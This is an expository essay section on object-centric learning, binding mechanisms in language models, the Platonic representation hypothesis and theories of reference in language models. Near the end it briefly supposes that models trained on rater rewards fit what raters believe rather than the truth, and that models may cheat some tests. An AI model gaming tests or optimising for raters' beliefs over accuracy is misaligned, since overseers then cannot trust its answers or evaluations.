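Gardens can easily break the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that each pixel depends on only one object, which fails when a flower casts a shadow on its neighbour. It also assumes that the picture determines everything in every slot, which fails when a leaf hides a flower. This second assumption also fails when the same rule draws two flowers, because swapping the contents of their slots leaves the picture unchanged. So the theorem applies to separating the objects in a scene, but it excludes the interchangeable objects that make individuals hard to identify.

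Later theorems extend the result. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a network that has learned objects can also handle combinations of them that it has never seen, and tests these conditions on synthetic images. *LinSlot* (2026) covers the properties within one slot, such as an object's colour and size. It assumes that these properties follow mixtures of bell curves, which generally lack the rotational symmetry that made the rotated sway and light indistinguishable from the real ones.

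On natural video, these methods are still far from following individual objects. In *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a leading slot method, SlotContrast, with a version without memory, which treats every frame separately. They scored how well each grouping of pixels agreed with the correct one, from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect agreement. Within single frames, the two were nearly equal, at 41.9 for SlotContrast and 41.7 for the version without memory. Over whole videos, SlotContrast scored 32.1 and the version without memory scored 12.1. The version without memory still found the objects but shuffled them between slots, so the slot with the dog in one frame might hold the cat in the next.

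SlotContrast doesn't seem to need the component that learns to predict what each slot will contain next in order to keep track of objects. When Li and colleagues removed it and simply started each frame with the previous frame's slots, the score rose slightly, to 33.0. The network seems to keep an object's identity by starting where it left off, much as people may do when they track identical moving shapes.

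Starting a slot from its last state is of little use after the camera has been off all night, so the robot would need a description of the flower that doesn't change when the flower leans. According to *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025), standard slot attention tends to mix an object's identity with its position, size and orientation. A variant called invariant slot attention separates identity from the other three by giving each slot its own frame of reference, much as Wentworth and Lorell separated a teacup's geometry from its trajectory.

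Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that segmentation networks largely do what slots were designed to do. They tested how well networks classify objects against misleading backgrounds, and cutting out each object with a segmentation network and describing it separately worked much better than slots. This is a good reason for the robot's designers to use a segmentation network, but it is weaker evidence that sensory data alone reveal objects, because people helped decide where to draw the outlines used in training.

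### Keeping properties with the right thing

An owner can also describe flowers in words, for example by telling a language model that the rose is in the blue pot and the lily is in the red one. The model then has to track which flower is in which pot. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models do this with binding identifiers, internal markers that a flower and its pot share. When they swapped the markers inside a model, its answers switched to match.

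*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a stricter version of this test. The model reads two pairs and then a question about one of them. The experimenters subtract the average internal state for questions about the first pair and add the average for questions about the second. They calculate these averages from half of the names and test on the other half. If the model gives the second pair's answer to a question about the first, the added vector must carry something like "second pair", because it can't contain information about names that weren't used to calculate it.

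*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) compares position in the list with two other possible identifiers. In the lexical mechanism, the model searches for the pair that contains the word in the question. In the reflexive mechanism, the model has already computed which word is the answer and holds a pointer to it.

An experimenter can tell the three apart by transplanting an internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model is given a text in which the rose is in the blue pot, the lily in the red, the tulip in the green and the iris in the white. Asked what is in the white pot, it should answer "iris". Before it answers, the experimenter replaces the internal state it uses for retrieval with one from another text, in which the first pair was a tulip in a red pot and the question was about the red pot.

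| What the transplanted state contains | Answer after the transplant |
|---|---|
| "The first pair" (positional) | rose |
| "The pair with the red pot" (lexical) | lily |
| "Tulip" (reflexive) | tulip |

Earlier experiments supported the positional mechanism, but they used only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that this mechanism no longer explains the models' behaviour when there are more pairs. The reflexive mechanism also fails if the word it points to doesn't occur in the new text.

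Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, seem to do something similar. Rim Assouel, Declan Campbell and Taylor Webb reported in 2025 that these models bind features using indexes based on location in the image. Vision networks also carry information about which patches of an image belong together. In a network trained without labels, patches of the same object have more similar internal descriptions than patches of different objects, and Li and colleagues use this signal to initialize their slots.

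The part of this evidence that concerns individuals is the positional identifiers. If a text mentions two roses that differ only in their order, a marker for "the second one" can distinguish them, but the word "rose" can't. Such a marker resembles Pylyshyn's visual index, which attaches to a thing without describing it. But the marker picks out an entry in a text or a place in a picture. If the owner comes back on Friday with a new photograph, the model has to assign new markers, and something else must connect them to Monday's.

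### Do separate networks form the same concepts?

The translation theorem for natural latents gives conditions under which two agents' variables must match, but only experiments can show whether trained networks meet them. The best-known claim that networks develop similar representations is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that pictures and texts are different projections of one underlying reality, and that networks trained on either come to represent that reality's statistical structure.

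To test whether two networks represent things similarly, researchers often give one a thousand pictures and the other the matching captions. For each item, they list the ten others that each network represents as most similar to it, then count how many appear on both lists. The lists of unrelated networks would overlap by about 1% by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grows as models become more capable.

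Some of that growth comes from how people measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two causes. Some scores depend on the networks' width, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each offer 900 chances of a good match, and deeper networks offer more. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the items many times to see what score chance alone would produce.

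*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the correction, similarity no longer rises much with network size when measured across the whole arrangement of items, but still does when measured between neighbours. The networks place the same pictures close to a picture of a rose, but not at the same distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis.

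The weaker claim may be too weak. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself make the growth disappear, so they consider the question about the whole arrangement open. That seems right for now, since the two sides disagree more about the correction than about the networks.

A shared design can evidently also make networks resemble one another, even before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. By its measure, untrained networks with random settings resembled one another more than trained networks did. The trained networks agreed mainly in the layers that process the input, and most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

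In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang prove that two simple networks can differ in width, depth and training data and still learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof covers deep linear networks, which only add and multiply by fixed weights. Most of the solutions that fit the data equally well don't match in this way, but the randomness in ordinary training leads the networks to ones that do. The result fails if the networks learn from unrelated data, or if each training step uses all the data at once.

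The proof doesn't cover the nonlinear networks that people use in practice. Agreement "up to a rotation" is also limited, because a rotation turned the sway of the flower and the brightness of the light into two mixtures of both. Someone with enough shared examples could work out the rotation and translate between the networks, but the networks' agreement alone wouldn't show which direction in either one stands for the flower.

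*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more general objection that convergence doesn't settle what a representation is about. Finding the same signal in two frogs wouldn't tell us whether it means "fly" or "dark shape". The objection is correct, but the robot and its owner could still cooperate quite well if they shared such an ambiguity and never encountered an object that fit one meaning but not the other.

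These experiments mostly concern kinds of objects rather than individual ones. Two networks can both place a photograph of a rose near photographs of other roses, even if neither can recognise a particular rose plant. To test for recognition of individuals, someone could photograph each of a hundred plants of one variety several times and check whether both networks group the photographs by plant.

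### Do a language model's words refer?

A model trained only on text has never received sensor data from a flower. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus learns to continue their messages convincingly, but it has never seen the things they write about. Bender and Koller concluded that training on the form of language alone can't teach a system what the words mean.

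Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that this asks too much of a speaker, since on the causal theory of names people can refer to Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him. The strings a model learns from also have histories that lead back to things in the world, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that these histories may be enough to connect the model's words to those things. An ant's trail that happened to spell "Feynman" in the sand would have no such history, so it wouldn't refer to anyone.

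Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the idea to much simpler programs. A program that chooses each word by looking at the previous thousand will mostly copy passages that people wrote, and the word "Shakespeare" in its output refers to Shakespeare just as it would in a photocopy. They think that even a program that picks single words at random from a text can inherit reference in this way. If so, this kind of reference is no evidence of whether the program understands or represents Shakespeare. The view is harder to apply to a model that invents a new name for something, because there is no earlier use to copy. They suggest that the model might then need something like intentions of its own.

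Intentions may also matter for names already in use. In Kripke's account, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet starts a new chain of use. The main remaining dispute is whether a language model has such intentions, or needs them.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors inside a language model could refer to things in the world, which they call the vector grounding problem. Drawing on functional theories like Millikan's, they argue that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and the system's history selected it for doing so. On this view, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer to things. Text carries much information about the world because people wrote much of it in response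 to the world. When people then train a model by rewarding accurate answers, they select its internal states for being right about things, not only for predicting the next word.

Selection is the weak step because people can reward only the answers that look accurate to them. The training history therefore fits "what is true of flowers" and "what the raters believe about flowers" about equally well. The garden robot's training outlines had the same flaw. Models rewarded through tests they can't easily cheat, such as whether a program runs, more plausibly refer to what the test measures.

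The causal argument is unusual among the results on trained networks because it works best for individuals. Once an owner has typed the name "Bowser", the model can use it to refer to one French bulldog, even if everything the model predicts about him is also true of other dogs. But this reference comes from the owner's use of the name and doesn't help the model find the dog. A model can write correctly about Bowser but draw a box around a different bulldog when it has to find him in a photograph of the dog park.
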